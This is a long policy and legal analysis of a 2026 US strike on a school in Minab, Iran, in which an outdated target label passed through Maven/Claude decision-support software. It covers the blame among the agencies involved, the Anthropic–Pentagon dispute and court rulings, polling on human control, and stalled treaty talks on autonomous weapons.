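### The intelligence agency

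The DIA supplied the label and oversees both the old target database and its delayed replacement, though it did not fire the missile. Because the DIA is part of the US government, its conduct can make the US responsible under international law, but the agency is not a separate defendant. Article 92 could apply to its uniformed staff but not to its civilian analysts.

Central Command can blame the agency for the bad entry, but American doctrine also gives the agency a partial defense. It instructs targeting officers to validate a label they inherit before using it, so the agency can blame Central Command for not checking. According to The Decoder, when Bloomberg asked about the databases, a DIA spokesperson pointed to the thorough work of assigned analysts and did not directly address the databases' flaws or the delay. One of those analysts had recorded the change at Minab years earlier, so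 the most serious fault may lie with the managers who left two systems unconnected.

### Palantir and Anthropic

Families who wanted to sue Palantir would probably have to show that defective software or the company's carelessness contributed to the deaths. Even then, Crootof writes, military contractors are indemnified from product liability. Taxpayers, soldiers and foreign civilians bear the consequences of a defect instead. A company that expects no liability for leaving out a safety check has less reason to build one unless its customer asks for it.

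Bo blames the users. She writes that platforms like Maven let planners choose which datasets to use and can flag how recent the data is. If officers failed to set these functions up properly, she argues, they broke the duty to take precautions. Her argument is hard to reconcile with reports that some officers expected warnings that never came, and that Palantir added new checks after the strike. Perhaps the earlier version could display a date but not warn users that the data was old. Only the Pentagon and Palantir know whether it could, and how much blame the company deserves largely depends on the answer.

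Just Security raises the further possibility that software like Maven "may have laundered" the old label by making it look like the result of new analysis. That might help explain why an officer trusted the label, but it would not transfer the officer's legal duty to the company.

Anthropic is further removed from the strike than Palantir, whose platform used Claude as one component. A claim against Anthropic would face the same obstacles as one against Palantir, and the families would also have to show that Claude contributed to this particular strike. Bo, relying on early reporting, thought Claude was unlikely to have been the main cause. She also warned that investigators may be unable to reconstruct how AI systems reached their recommendations, and suggested logs that record each step. Without such logs, neither the families nor Anthropic could prove whether Claude was at fault.

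### "A human makes the final decision"

In a Bloomberg interview in June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the strike "a really terrible thing to happen" and said that the company did not know exactly how the military had used its models. He also said that the military's use of Claude had not violated Anthropic's policies. The company's principle is that "a human makes the final decision", and he thought the military had followed it.

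The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026) objects that someone who does not know how the model was used cannot know whether the principle was obeyed. The objection is a little unfair, since Amodei said "I think" and could reasonably infer from the military's stated procedures that an officer had approved the strike. He was probably right. David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said in October that he also believed a human had made the final decision, according to EconoTimes. But Amodei was relying on the Pentagon's account of its own conduct, which his company apparently had no way to check.

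Amnesty International USA's *Four Months After Horrific Minab School Airstrike, Accountability Delayed* (2026) accused Amodei of shifting the blame to an unnamed "human". He was referring to the last person in the chain, who may have been among the least able to spot the mistake. By the time the target reached the approving officer, the DIA had labeled the building as military, Central Command's staff had turned it into coordinates, and Maven had reportedly recommended it. The officer could have refused, but would have needed a reason to doubt all three.

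The people who could most easily have prevented the strike acted earlier. They include the managers who left the analyst's note out of the target database, the leaders who cut the civilian harm staff, and the commanders who reportedly bypassed the warnings. They were all human too, so saying "a human decided" does little to show who is to blame.

The principle still has some value because the laws of war apply to people, and if a machine had selected the school without anyone's approval, prosecutors would have even more trouble finding someone to charge. But it sets only a minimum condition, which an officer can meet by approving targets without looking at them. Hamza Chaudhry, who works at the same institute as Hehir, has warned that faster targeting could reduce human decisions to a "rubber stamp", according to The Next Web. Shanahan, the general who created Project Maven, raised a related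 worry at a Stanford workshop: "You may have a thousand targets, but are they the right targets?"

### Crootof's argument

Rebecca Crootof, a law professor at the University of Richmond, thinks the argument about Claude distracts from the real fault in the Pentagon's process for selecting targets. She compares Minab with two earlier American strikes in Afghanistan: a 2015 strike on a medical facility that killed at least 42 people, and the 2021 strike in Kabul. She writes that in both cases operators read ambiguous information as confirmation that they had found a legitimate target. The military called one a tragic incident and the other a tragic mistake, and she expects it to describe Minab in similar words.

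She does think AI can cause harm. It can spread the effects of bad data and human bias over many more targets, and it makes errors of its own. In one test by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, eight Marines fooled a system trained to recognize Marines. Some somersaulted, some hid under a cardboard box and one pretended to be a fir tree.

Crootof says that keeping a human in the loop "is not a solution", because people defer to machines and badly designed displays mislead them. She cites a 2017 accident that killed ten sailors on the destroyer USS John S. McCain, which a confusing navigation interface led to. Operators may also feel less troubled by a hard ethical decision if they can hand it to a machine. A military can reduce most of these problems by designing the whole process around what people and software each do badly, but only if its leaders care enough to do so.

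In Hehir's view, the Pentagon had begun to take civilian harm seriously but stopped when Hegseth's department scrapped its civilian harm program, which had included plans to use AI to reduce the risk. She argues that sparing civilians also makes a military more effective, citing research that found special operations missions succeeded more often as their rate of civilian harm fell. She does not expect companies to act as a check either, because contractors usually have a strong incentive to exaggerate what their products can do. She treats Anthropic's public warning about Claude as an exception, and the government's retaliation as a lesson to other companies.

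*AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, a legal analysis published by Opinio Juris (2026), argues that AI can "amplify and institutionalize existing failures" by changing the conditions in which people exercise judgment, even when the software makes no mistake of its own.

Finally, Crootof argues that the law leaves a gap. She thinks criminal liability should require willful wrongdoing and that states should be responsible only for wrongful acts, but under these standards nobody is liable for a truly accidental strike, and the victims have no right to compensation. Even a conviction or a ruling against a state does not guarantee a particular family any money.

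She proposes a mechanism to compensate civilians harmed in war, including by accidents. It would give families formal recognition and some redress, and give militaries a reason to take more care. She does not claim that it would end accidents or prevent war crimes.

The Minab strike may not be the kind of accident Crootof has in mind. If Just Security is right about the missing precautions, the US broke international law and already owes reparation, but the families have no way to collect it. Her mechanism could still help them, because they would not have to wait for a classified report or prove whose fault the strike was.

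It might do less to change the military's behavior. If the US paid $100,000 for each of the 157 named victims, the total would be $15.7 million, about 1 percent of the $1.3 billion that The Next Web gives as the value of Palantir's Maven contract. A military could afford that without changing anything, so the mechanism would probably need to publish findings as well as pay claims. Governments would also have to consent to it, and few would find it easy to pay families in a country they were still bombing. Crootof admits that arguing for it now feels like "shouting into the wind".

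### Where Crootof and Hehir differ

Crootof and Hehir agree about many of the problems. Both think that AI multiplies errors, that people trust software too readily, and that a quick human approval protects nobody. Both also want the law to change.

Hehir asks for binding rules on the technology, including "clear human responsibility for every targeting decision", while Crootof focuses on the institution, which she says already has the tools it needs to use AI responsibly. Her compensation mechanism would have covered both strikes in Afghanistan whether or not AI was involved, but rules for AI would not apply to a strike planned without it.

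Given Crootof's argument, Hehir's demand for a responsible human also carries a risk. If a military names one person for each target, it may blame the officer who clicked "approve" rather than the people who designed the process. Hehir probably doesn't want that, since she also calls for legal review and proof of reliability before anyone deploys a system. Her rule would work better if it named several people, such as whoever vouched for the intelligence, whoever certified the software and whoever set the pace of strikes.

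### What Congress has done

Albergotti reported that more than 120 Democratic members of Congress asked Hegseth in a March letter how much the military had used AI in Iran and whether it would investigate Minab as a war crime. According to Amnesty International USA, a White House spokesperson said that month that the Pentagon would release a full report.

By June, senators from both parties had lost patience waiting for the Pentagon's investigations into civilian harm. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defense bill that would limit Hegseth's office to 25 percent of its travel funds until he handed over several of them unredacted, including the one on Minab. Associated Press' *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026) said the Pentagon was believed to have finished the Minab investigation in May.

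The threat is fairly weak. It would affect Hegseth only if the final law includes it, and it would limit his travel but not the budget for the war or for Maven. The bill would send the documents to the House and Senate armed services committees, so the families in Minab might still not see them.

More than two dozen Democratic senators, led by Kirsten Gillibrand, then asked for an unclassified account within a week and a plan to prevent another such strike. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported the letter on July 13. The senators said Minab would be the US military's worst incident of civilian harm since 1991, when it bombed a shelter in Iraq and killed more than 400 people. A Pentagon official replied that the investigation was "ongoing". In June, President Trump had said of the missile, "I don't think it was us."

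The delay later began to look deliberate. According to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), Bloomberg reported in October that the Minab report had been nearly finished for months, and that Hegseth's advisers had told staff it would not be released until after the November 3 midterm elections at the earliest. A month after the elections, the Pentagon had still published nothing. Republican losses may give the administration's critics more power to demand the report when the new Congress meets in January.

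Even a full report might not lead to severe punishments. After the 2015 strike in Afghanistan, the military disciplined 16 people but brought no criminal charges, and after the Kabul strike it disciplined nobody. Investigators have interviewed service members involved in the Minab strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, so the Pentagon presumably knows who prepared the target and who approved it. Families and outside prosecutors don't have those names, so they can hardly bring a case against an individual.

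## How widely shared is the concern she describes?

Most Americans want a person to approve any use of lethal force, and did before the war in Iran began. Hehir says public unease is growing, but the polls from 2026 can't confirm a rise because they asked different questions. The public figures she lists mostly called for limits on autonomous weapons. Anthropic, also on her list, objected to two particular uses of its AI but not to AI-assisted targeting.

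### What the polls asked

ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports a poll that Morning Consult conducted for a technology think tank three days before the war. A week into the war, Morning Consult ran another for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which released it as *National Tracking Poll* (2026). Demand Progress (2026), a progressive group, polled likely voters the same weekend. Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) surveyed registered voters shortly afterwards. Gallup had asked about AI weapons the year before, according to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025).

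| Date | Poll and sample | Question, shortened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported September 2025 | Gallup, in Axios | Should the US develop AI-enabled weapons? | 48% oppose, 39% support |
| February 25, 2026 | ITIF, 1,976 adults | Should a human always make the final decision before any use of lethal force? | 79% yes |
| March 6–8, 2026 | ARI, 2,200 adults | Should a human operator have to approve lethal force before an AI-powered system can kill? | 72% support, 13% oppose |
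| March 6–8, 2026 | Demand Progress, 1,251 likely voters | Should the government be able to compel AI companies to give the military unrestricted access? | 53% no |
| March 8–12, 2026 | Change Research, 1,541 registered voters | Do you side with Anthropic or with Hegseth? | 47% Anthropic, 31% Hegseth |

The two Morning Consult polls come closest to a before-and-after comparison. The second figure is lower, but that doesn't mean concern fell, because the first question was about a principle and the second was about a requirement.

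Poll results on AI weapons depend heavily on how the question is worded. Gallup found more opposition than support for developing them, but opinions changed when people imagined another country building them. In the ITIF poll, 71 percent agreed that the US should research and develop AI-controlled weapons when the question mentioned defending against enemies who might use them, but only 21 percent wanted to deploy such weapons.

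None of these questions described software like Maven, which suggests targets to an officer. Admiral Cooper's assurance that humans make every final decision would satisfy most of the people who wanted a human to decide, even if the officer spent only four seconds on each decision. The polls show wide agreement with Hehir about autonomous weapons, but they don't show what people think of Maven. They are also all American, so they can't support a claim about the public in Israel, Europe or Iran.

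### Opposition to the war

In the war's first week, 56 percent of Americans opposed the military action and 44 percent supported it, according to PBS News' *Majority of Americans oppose military action in Iran, new poll finds* (2026). AP-NORC's *Most say the war with Iran is not worth fighting* (2026) reported that by late July, 64 percent thought the war had not been worth fighting. People could hold either view without being concerned about the military's use of AI.

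Party differences help separate views of the war from views on human control of lethal force. In July, 61 percent of Republicans thought the war worthwhile, compared with 10 percent of Democrats. But in the February poll on lethal force, 81 percent of each party wanted a human to make the final decision. Trump's war had not yet started, so that view evidently reflects more than dislike of it.

Opinion about Anthropic looks much more like opinion about the war. Change Research found that 78 percent of Democrats sided with the company and 62 percent of Republicans with Hegseth. Hehir treats the dispute as a sign of widespread concern about military AI, but some of those Democrats may simply have been siding against the administration. Two days before the Pentagon's deadline, 56 percent of Americans had heard little or nothing about the dispute.

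### Anthropic's two limits

The best record of the dispute is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin. Anthropic's terms let the Pentagon use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing these limits, which were purely contractual. The Pentagon still gave the company a top secret clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

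That fall the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. It was pressing four leading AI companies for such terms, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance AI would make possible.

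Hehir writes that the government tried to punish Anthropic "for trying to put guardrails" on its systems, though the guardrails were already in the contract and the company refused to remove them.

On February 24, Hegseth met Amodei, called his concerns "understandable" and gave him until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. Otherwise, Hegseth said, he would label Anthropic a supply chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits. Together, the threats treated the company as both essential and a danger to national security. Amodei replied that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience accede" (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Anthropic refuses to bend to Pentagon on AI safeguards*).

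About an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. Hegseth then barred military contractors from doing any business with the company, even outside defense. The bombing of Iran began the next day, and the military kept using Claude.

Hegseth formally applied the supply chain label on March 3. The next day Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had negotiated with Amodei and written the memo justifying the label, emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

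### The Pentagon's reasons

The Pentagon's basic argument is that elected leaders and the officers under them, not a supplier, should decide how to fight within the law. The America First Policy Institute filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the appeals court. Its senior fellow Joel Thayer said a company cannot embed itself in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations".

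Officials also worried about depending on one supplier. According to Ma (2026), in *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’*, Michael used that phrase for when defense leaders realized how indispensable Anthropic had become and that they might lose access to it. He said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the military would have to call the company each time it needed an exception to its limits. An officer facing incoming missiles would probably not have time to wait for someone in San Francisco to answer. Michael also said an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Press reports in the court record linked the episode to the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

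These are good reasons to choose another supplier, but weaker reasons to call Anthropic a security threat. Lin found it undisputed that the company cannot alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and that Amodei had told officials he had no objection to Claude's use in the operation in question. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

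### Two courts

Hegseth had used two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. When Hehir wrote of "attempted retaliation" in April, Lin had already blocked the measures challenged in her court. On August 27 Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its speech. She struck down Trump's government-wide ban, Hegseth's ban on contractors doing business with Anthropic, and one of the two labels, but the Pentagon remained free to stop buying Claude.

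The appeals court in Washington heard the challenge to the other label and on April 8 refused to suspend it, weighing the financial harm to one company against the danger of judges managing military technology during a war, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On September 25 it upheld the label 2–1. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down and cause operations to fail, as quoted in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

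The majority answered the point that Anthropic cannot access an installed model by saying that the Pentagon will want newer versions, and Anthropic shapes how each one behaves. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the judges wrote that the military can't rely on systems "trapped in amber". This is true, but OpenAI, Google and xAI shape their new models too. The natural protection is to test each version before using it, and Lin noted that the government had not explained why its testing would be insufficient.

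The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the law did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). She warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice between obeying and being labeled a threat.

Both rulings can stand because the law in the Washington case defines a supply chain risk more broadly. But the judges disagree about whether the Pentagon's motive was "retaliation", as Hehir calls it. Lin found that it was retaliation for criticism, while the Washington majority found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term.

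On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling would expose American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it.

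The Pentagon has meanwhile replaced Claude. Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that the Pentagon added ChatGPT and Grok to its general AI portal on August 31. Removing Claude from classified work took longer than planned because so many systems used it. In *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, 정 (2026) cites a BBC report that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products by October 5.

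### OpenAI and its customers

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement prohibited domestic mass surveillance and required human responsibility for the use of force. In an internal memo that later leaked, Amodei told his staff that the safeguards were "safety theater". He was criticizing a rival that had just taken over his customer, but the two companies' positions did differ. Anthropic wanted its contract to forbid some lawful uses, and the Pentagon had insisted that no supplier could forbid them.

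Some consumers took Anthropic's side. Claude passed ChatGPT in US phone app downloads for the first time that week, according to Sensor Tower figures in The Independent's *Anthropic’s stance against military use of AI underscores growing skepticism* (2026). A photograph in the Atlantic Council's *The Anthropic standoff reveals a larger crisis of trust over AI* (2026) shows a display that protesters set up near the Capitol on March 6 against OpenAI's decision.

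The downloads are evidence of a backlash, as Hehir says, but they don't show why people downloaded Claude, and a week of headlines would have made many people curious about it. American forces were using Claude in Iran, so anyone who switched to it to avoid supporting AI in war chose a model that was already being used in one.

### The people on her list

Hehir describes "a broad and undeniable chorus" for strong rules on military AI. Her list is broad, but most of the people on it spoke before the war in Iran. In October 2023, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the Red Cross president, Mirjana Spoljaric, jointly asked governments to agree by 2026 on a treaty banning some autonomous weapons and restricting others. Pope Francis told the G7 summit in 2024 that no machine should ever choose to take a human life. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, asked the UN General Assembly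 in September 2025 for global rules on AI in weapons.

Pope Leo XIV came closer to Hehir's worry about human control when he criticized political and military leaders for delegating decisions about life and death to machines, in his message for the World Day of Peace in January 2026. Leaders could delegate those decisions even if an officer still had to click "approve".

Zelenskyy is the most awkward name on the list, because Ukrainian companies are developing drones with automatic targeting and hope to reduce the operator's role. His appeal may still be sincere, since a country under attack from Russian drones might want rules that bind both sides but be unwilling to disarm alone. But his support for rules in general is weak evidence that Ukraine would accept strict ones during the war.

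By Hehir's count, 1,035 employees of Google and OpenAI signed an open letter asking their companies' leaders to refuse the same two uses that Anthropic refused, domestic mass surveillance and killing without human oversight. The letter is therefore not a protest against Maven. Employees of both companies also filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the Washington case.

The same is true of Anthropic. Amodei said the company had "never raised objections to particular military operations", and its terms allowed Claude to help people choose targets. He objected to autonomous weapons partly because AI was not yet reliable enough. Better models might remove that objection, whereas Hehir thinks more capable weapons would still be dangerous. Anthropic supports her on autonomous weapons for now, but it sold part of the system she criticizes to the military.

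### Were they arguing about the wrong issues?

Hehir thinks the government's treatment of Anthropic shows that governments are emphasizing "the wrong issues" as they seek a battlefield advantage. For the war in Iran, she has a good case. Neither of Anthropic's limits would have affected the strike on the Minab school, which involved no autonomous weapon and no surveillance of Americans. In the last days of February, while Hegseth and Amodei were arguing about contract language, officers were rushing to finish a target list that included the school.

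Just Security's *How Iran, Anthropic-DoD Dispute Show the Need for Protective AI*, by a former member of the Pentagon's civilian protection center, makes a similar complaint. The Pentagon had budgeted over $13 billion for AI in fiscal year 2026 but apparently had no program for AI that protects civilians. Such a program might have funded no-strike lists that update themselves, or models of what happens to a hospital when a strike cuts off its power. The article says the Anthropic-DoD dispute rightly drew attention to autonomous weapons, but that hardly anyone was asking what military AI should be built to protect.

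Mariarosaria Taddeo, a professor at Oxford, had a different objection, telling Channel 4 News that international law should set the moral limits on AI in war, not Amodei or the Pentagon. A company's limits can disappear when the military changes supplier, as Anthropic's did. Some members of Congress also wanted more oversight, but none of those NBC News contacted wanted to remove AI from the military completely, according to The Week's *Does the Iran war mark the beginning of a new era* (2026).

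But the quarrel was not purely a distraction, because the California case made public some details of how the military tests Claude before using it. Those details came from Anthropic, not the Pentagon. Hehir's criticism also partly applies to her own essay, since the rule she explicitly asks for is about autonomous weapons, the subject that dominated the quarrel.

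## Would the rules she proposes have prevented the harm?

A treaty on autonomous weapons would almost certainly not have prevented the strike on the Minab school. By all accounts a person approved the target, and the missiles flew to coordinates that officers had given them. Hehir also calls for reliable and transparent systems, which might have helped if that requirement covered targeting software. But a rule requiring someone to check each fixed target against recent evidence would have had a better chance of preventing it, and the US could adopt one without other countries' agreement.

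### What she asks for

Hehir wants binding national and international rules "requiring meaningful human control over autonomous weapons". She says this means clear human responsibility for every targeting decision, legal and ethical review before deployment, verified reliability and transparency, and strict limits on where, when and how militaries use the systems.

The scope of these rules is unclear. The phrase "autonomous weapons" suggests only weapons that choose their own targets, but "every targeting decision" could include an officer approving a target in Maven. She probably intends the broader meaning, since so much of her essay is about decision support. She also doesn't say who would test the systems or what the limits would be, so anyone applying her demands to a real strike has to supply those details.

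### What counts as meaningful human control?

The British campaign group Article 36 brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013, and governments still disagree about what it requires.

The loosest test is whether a person authorizes each attack. The Jerusalem Post's *UN 'killer robots' talks end without binding agreement, militaries resist* uses this test, defining autonomous weapons as those that can attack "without requiring separate human authorization" each time. The Pentagon's directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and does not use the word "control". A commander might meet that standard by deciding to send a drone to hunt for radars, even if nobody approves the particular radar it hits.

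Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed a stricter test in 2015, which requires people to make conscious, informed decisions and to know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that an attack is lawful. Engineers must also have tested the weapon, and its operators must have trained on it. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a broader standard, under which the whole system of people and machines must respond to the facts that matter morally, and at least one person must understand both the system and their own responsibility for what it does.

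An officer at Central Command could have passed the loosest test by clicking "approve". Whether the same officer passed Horowitz and Scharre's test is arguable, because the officer may have had good reason to think the file was complete. The targeting process clearly failed the philosophers' test, because it never responded to the fact that children had been attending the school for about a decade. A treaty that requires "meaningful human control" but adopts the loosest test would therefore permit the hurried approvals that worry Hehir.

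### The Red Cross's proposal

The ICRC has proposed more concrete rules since 2021. They would ban autonomous weapons that target people, and those whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. Militaries could use other autonomous weapons only against objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, and only where no civilians are present. The rules would also limit the area, duration and scale of each use, and require that a person be able to supervise the weapon and switch it off.

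These rules fit the Russian drone attack in Zaporizhzhia much better than the strike on Minab. The drone was searching for propane tanks, so the ban on targeting people would not have covered it. But a gas station is not military by nature and this one was in a city, so the attack would have broken the other restrictions if Russia had accepted them. None of the rules would have applied at Minab, because the weapon did not select its own target.

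### Her demands, applied to Minab

Suppose that Hehir's demands had bound the US in February 2026, that they covered software like Maven, and that officers obeyed them. Suppose also that, as publicly reported about the strike, the school's outdated label came from an old intelligence file, a person approved the target, and some officers expected Maven to catch stale information.

Clear human responsibility would have changed little by itself, because somebody already had the authority to approve the target. It might have prevented the harm if an officer had been required to sign a statement that evidence from the past six months showed the building was still military. An officer relying on a seven-year-old image could not honestly have signed it.

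Legal review before deployment would have addressed the harm less directly. Additional Protocol I already requires its members to check whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare is lawful, and the US reviews weapons under its own policy. It is debatable whether software that only recommends targets needs such a review. Even if reviewers had examined Maven, they would have found the problem only by asking where its data came from and what its users believed the program would check, because the faulty entry was in data from elsewhere.

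Requiring proof of reliability could have exposed that misunderstanding, but only if the tests covered outdated targets and not just how well Maven recognizes tanks. Testers could have given officers a list of 200 old targets, including 20 buildings that had since become schools or clinics, and counted how many of the 20 the officers and the software caught. If Maven was not built to find such errors, the test would probably have revealed it, and the Pentagon could have warned its staff.

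Transparency might also have helped if it meant showing the approving officer the date of the latest image and any notes that contradicted the label. But senior commanders reportedly bypassed a similar, more general warning.

The effect of limiting where, when and how militaries use these systems would depend on the limits chosen. A ban on using Maven to plan strikes on schools would not have protected this school, because the records listed it as a military building. A ban on striking any fixed target without recent evidence would have been much more useful. A limit on the pace of strikes could have given reviewers more time, and it is the only one of her demands that might reduce the total harm from a thousand lawful strikes.

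### What "130 governments" means

Hehir writes that 130 governments have declared support for a binding agreement on autonomous weapons. The number probably comes from a running tally of governments' public statements kept by Automated Decision Research, a monitoring project of the campaign group Stop Killer Robots.

A government can publicly support a treaty in general without committing to any particular text. Halfway through the November 2026 review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, Stop Killer Robots counted fewer supporters, according to the title of its *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Part of the difference is that some of the treaty's supporters are not among the convention's 128 members.

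More states support resolutions at the UN General Assembly, but those resolutions are less demanding. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) reports that a resolution passed in committee in November 2025 with 156 states in favour, 5 against and 8 abstaining. The resolution called for the convention's members to finish drafting the elements of an agreement "with a view to future negotiation", which the campaign described as a "modest approach". Two months earlier, only 42 states had signed a joint statement saying they were ready to negotiate from the existing draft. Support for the annual resolution rose again in October 2026, to 163 states, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

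So Hehir is right that most governments favor a treaty. The difficulty is that the countries with the most advanced weapons mostly don't.

### Where the military powers stand

| Country | UN committee vote, 2023 | UN General Assembly vote, 2024 | Position on a binding treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | For | For | Opposed in November 2026 |
| Russia | Against | Against | Opposed in November 2026 |
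| Israel | Abstained | Abstained | Opposed in November 2026 |
| India | Against | Abstained | A key opponent of negotiations, according to campaigners |
| China | Abstained | Abstained | Has proposed a narrow ban |

Computer Weekly listed the countries that opposed the 2023 resolution or abstained, and Human Rights Watch (2024) did the same for the following year's resolution. A country can vote for these resolutions and still oppose binding rules. The US supported both resolutions, but The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* reports that in November 2026 it joined Russia and Israel in opposing binding rules, which about 100 countries wanted. India's position in the table comes from Lex International, a Geneva group that funds work on a treaty, as quoted in Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

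China's position is harder to classify. In 2022 its diplomats proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which they described as combining several features, including being impossible to stop after launch. A drone with an off switch could fall outside that definition, so China could support the ban and still build almost any autonomous weapon it wanted.

China and the US have found it easier to agree about nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping said that people, not AI, should control any decision to use them. That statement does not cover cruise missiles with conventional warheads, and neither country can inspect the other's software to check compliance.

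### How the talks ran aground

States have used the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty, to restrict landmines and ban blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

In August 2026 the UN Secretary-General and the president of the Red Cross repeated their joint call for a treaty. In a statement published by the ICRC, they described the autonomous targeting of humans by machines as a "moral red line" that the world was close to crossing, and called the November conference the clearest path to negotiations. They wanted a mixture of bans and restrictions, and ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* notes that they did not call for a blanket ban.

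In early September the convention's members agreed on a text that defined autonomous weapons. But American and Russian diplomats had cut several safeguards from it on the last day, according to a Washington Post investigation summarized in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (谭, 2026). The deleted passages required weapons to work predictably and reliably, and militaries to take ethics into account. The two delegations each brought about ten lawyers and made changes too fast for smaller delegations to follow.

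They also removed a requirement for people to review targets selected by AI, as IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) reported. That requirement nearly addressed Hehir's worry about decision support. It would not have been enough at Minab unless it had also specified what a review must include, because analysts had reviewed the building several times and kept the wrong label.

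*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026, Lex International) gives the fullest account of the November conference. Early in the week, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. About a dozen states wanted to finish within a year. By Thursday evening, diplomats had proposed "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate".

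The supporters made further concessions on Friday night. At around 2 a.m. on Saturday, they were offering to negotiate "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", leaving open whether it would be binding. Russia reportedly still objected, and by 3:30 "negotiate" had been changed to "elaborate" and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had been removed. Løvold blames both countries in his headline, but his account of the last night is mostly about Russia, whose chief delegate reportedly claimed to have no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations.

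The members have until 2028 to "elaborate" an agreement that may or may not be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Max Tegmark, who founded the institute where Hehir works, complained that states had settled for talking about the problem "for the 14th year". A more hopeful diplomat, quoted in The Jerusalem Post, said a protocol "remains a possibility". Russia and the US can each veto an agreement, so this process looks unlikely to produce strong binding rules by 2028.

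### What the US requires of itself

The Pentagon's 2023 directive is still the main American policy on autonomous weapons, but it may not last. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days, and by late September the government had not published a new version, 谭 reported. Several of the directive's provisions resembled provisions the US had helped delete from the UN text. A government might reasonably refuse to let other countries hold it to a rule that it accepts at home, where it can rewrite the rule. It might also be planning to drop the rule at home.

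The US has already promised much of what Hehir wants, but nobody can enforce those promises. In 2023 it launched a political declaration on military AI, which more than 50 other states have endorsed. The declaration covers decision-support software as well as weapons. It calls for rigorous testing, for systems that defense personnel can audit, and for training that teaches users what their systems cannot do and reduces automation bias. If some officers really did expect Maven to flag old intelligence, their training fell short of that promise, which supports Hehir's view that voluntary commitments are not enough.

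But binding laws also depend on officials to carry them out. Congress wrote the Pentagon's civilian protection center into law in 2022, and Hegseth's department still dismissed most of the people working on civilian harm. The Senate committee's threat to Hegseth's travel money would not add a check on any future target.

### Safeguards that need no treaty

Several simpler measures would have addressed the known causes of the Minab strike more directly.

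| Measure | What it might have done at Minab | Main weakness | Likely time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty on autonomous weapons | Nothing | Any member of the convention can block it | 2028 at the earliest |
| Binding rules for targeting software | Forced a test of how Maven and its users handle old data | Governments have not agreed on what to require | Years |
| Mandatory target vetting | Required recent evidence before the strike | Reviewers may trust the old label | Months |
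| Linked databases | Brought the analyst's 2019 note to the people building the target list | Someone still has to act on the note | Probably years |
| Restored civilian harm staff | Compared the target list with schools on public maps | Another defense secretary could dismiss them | Months |
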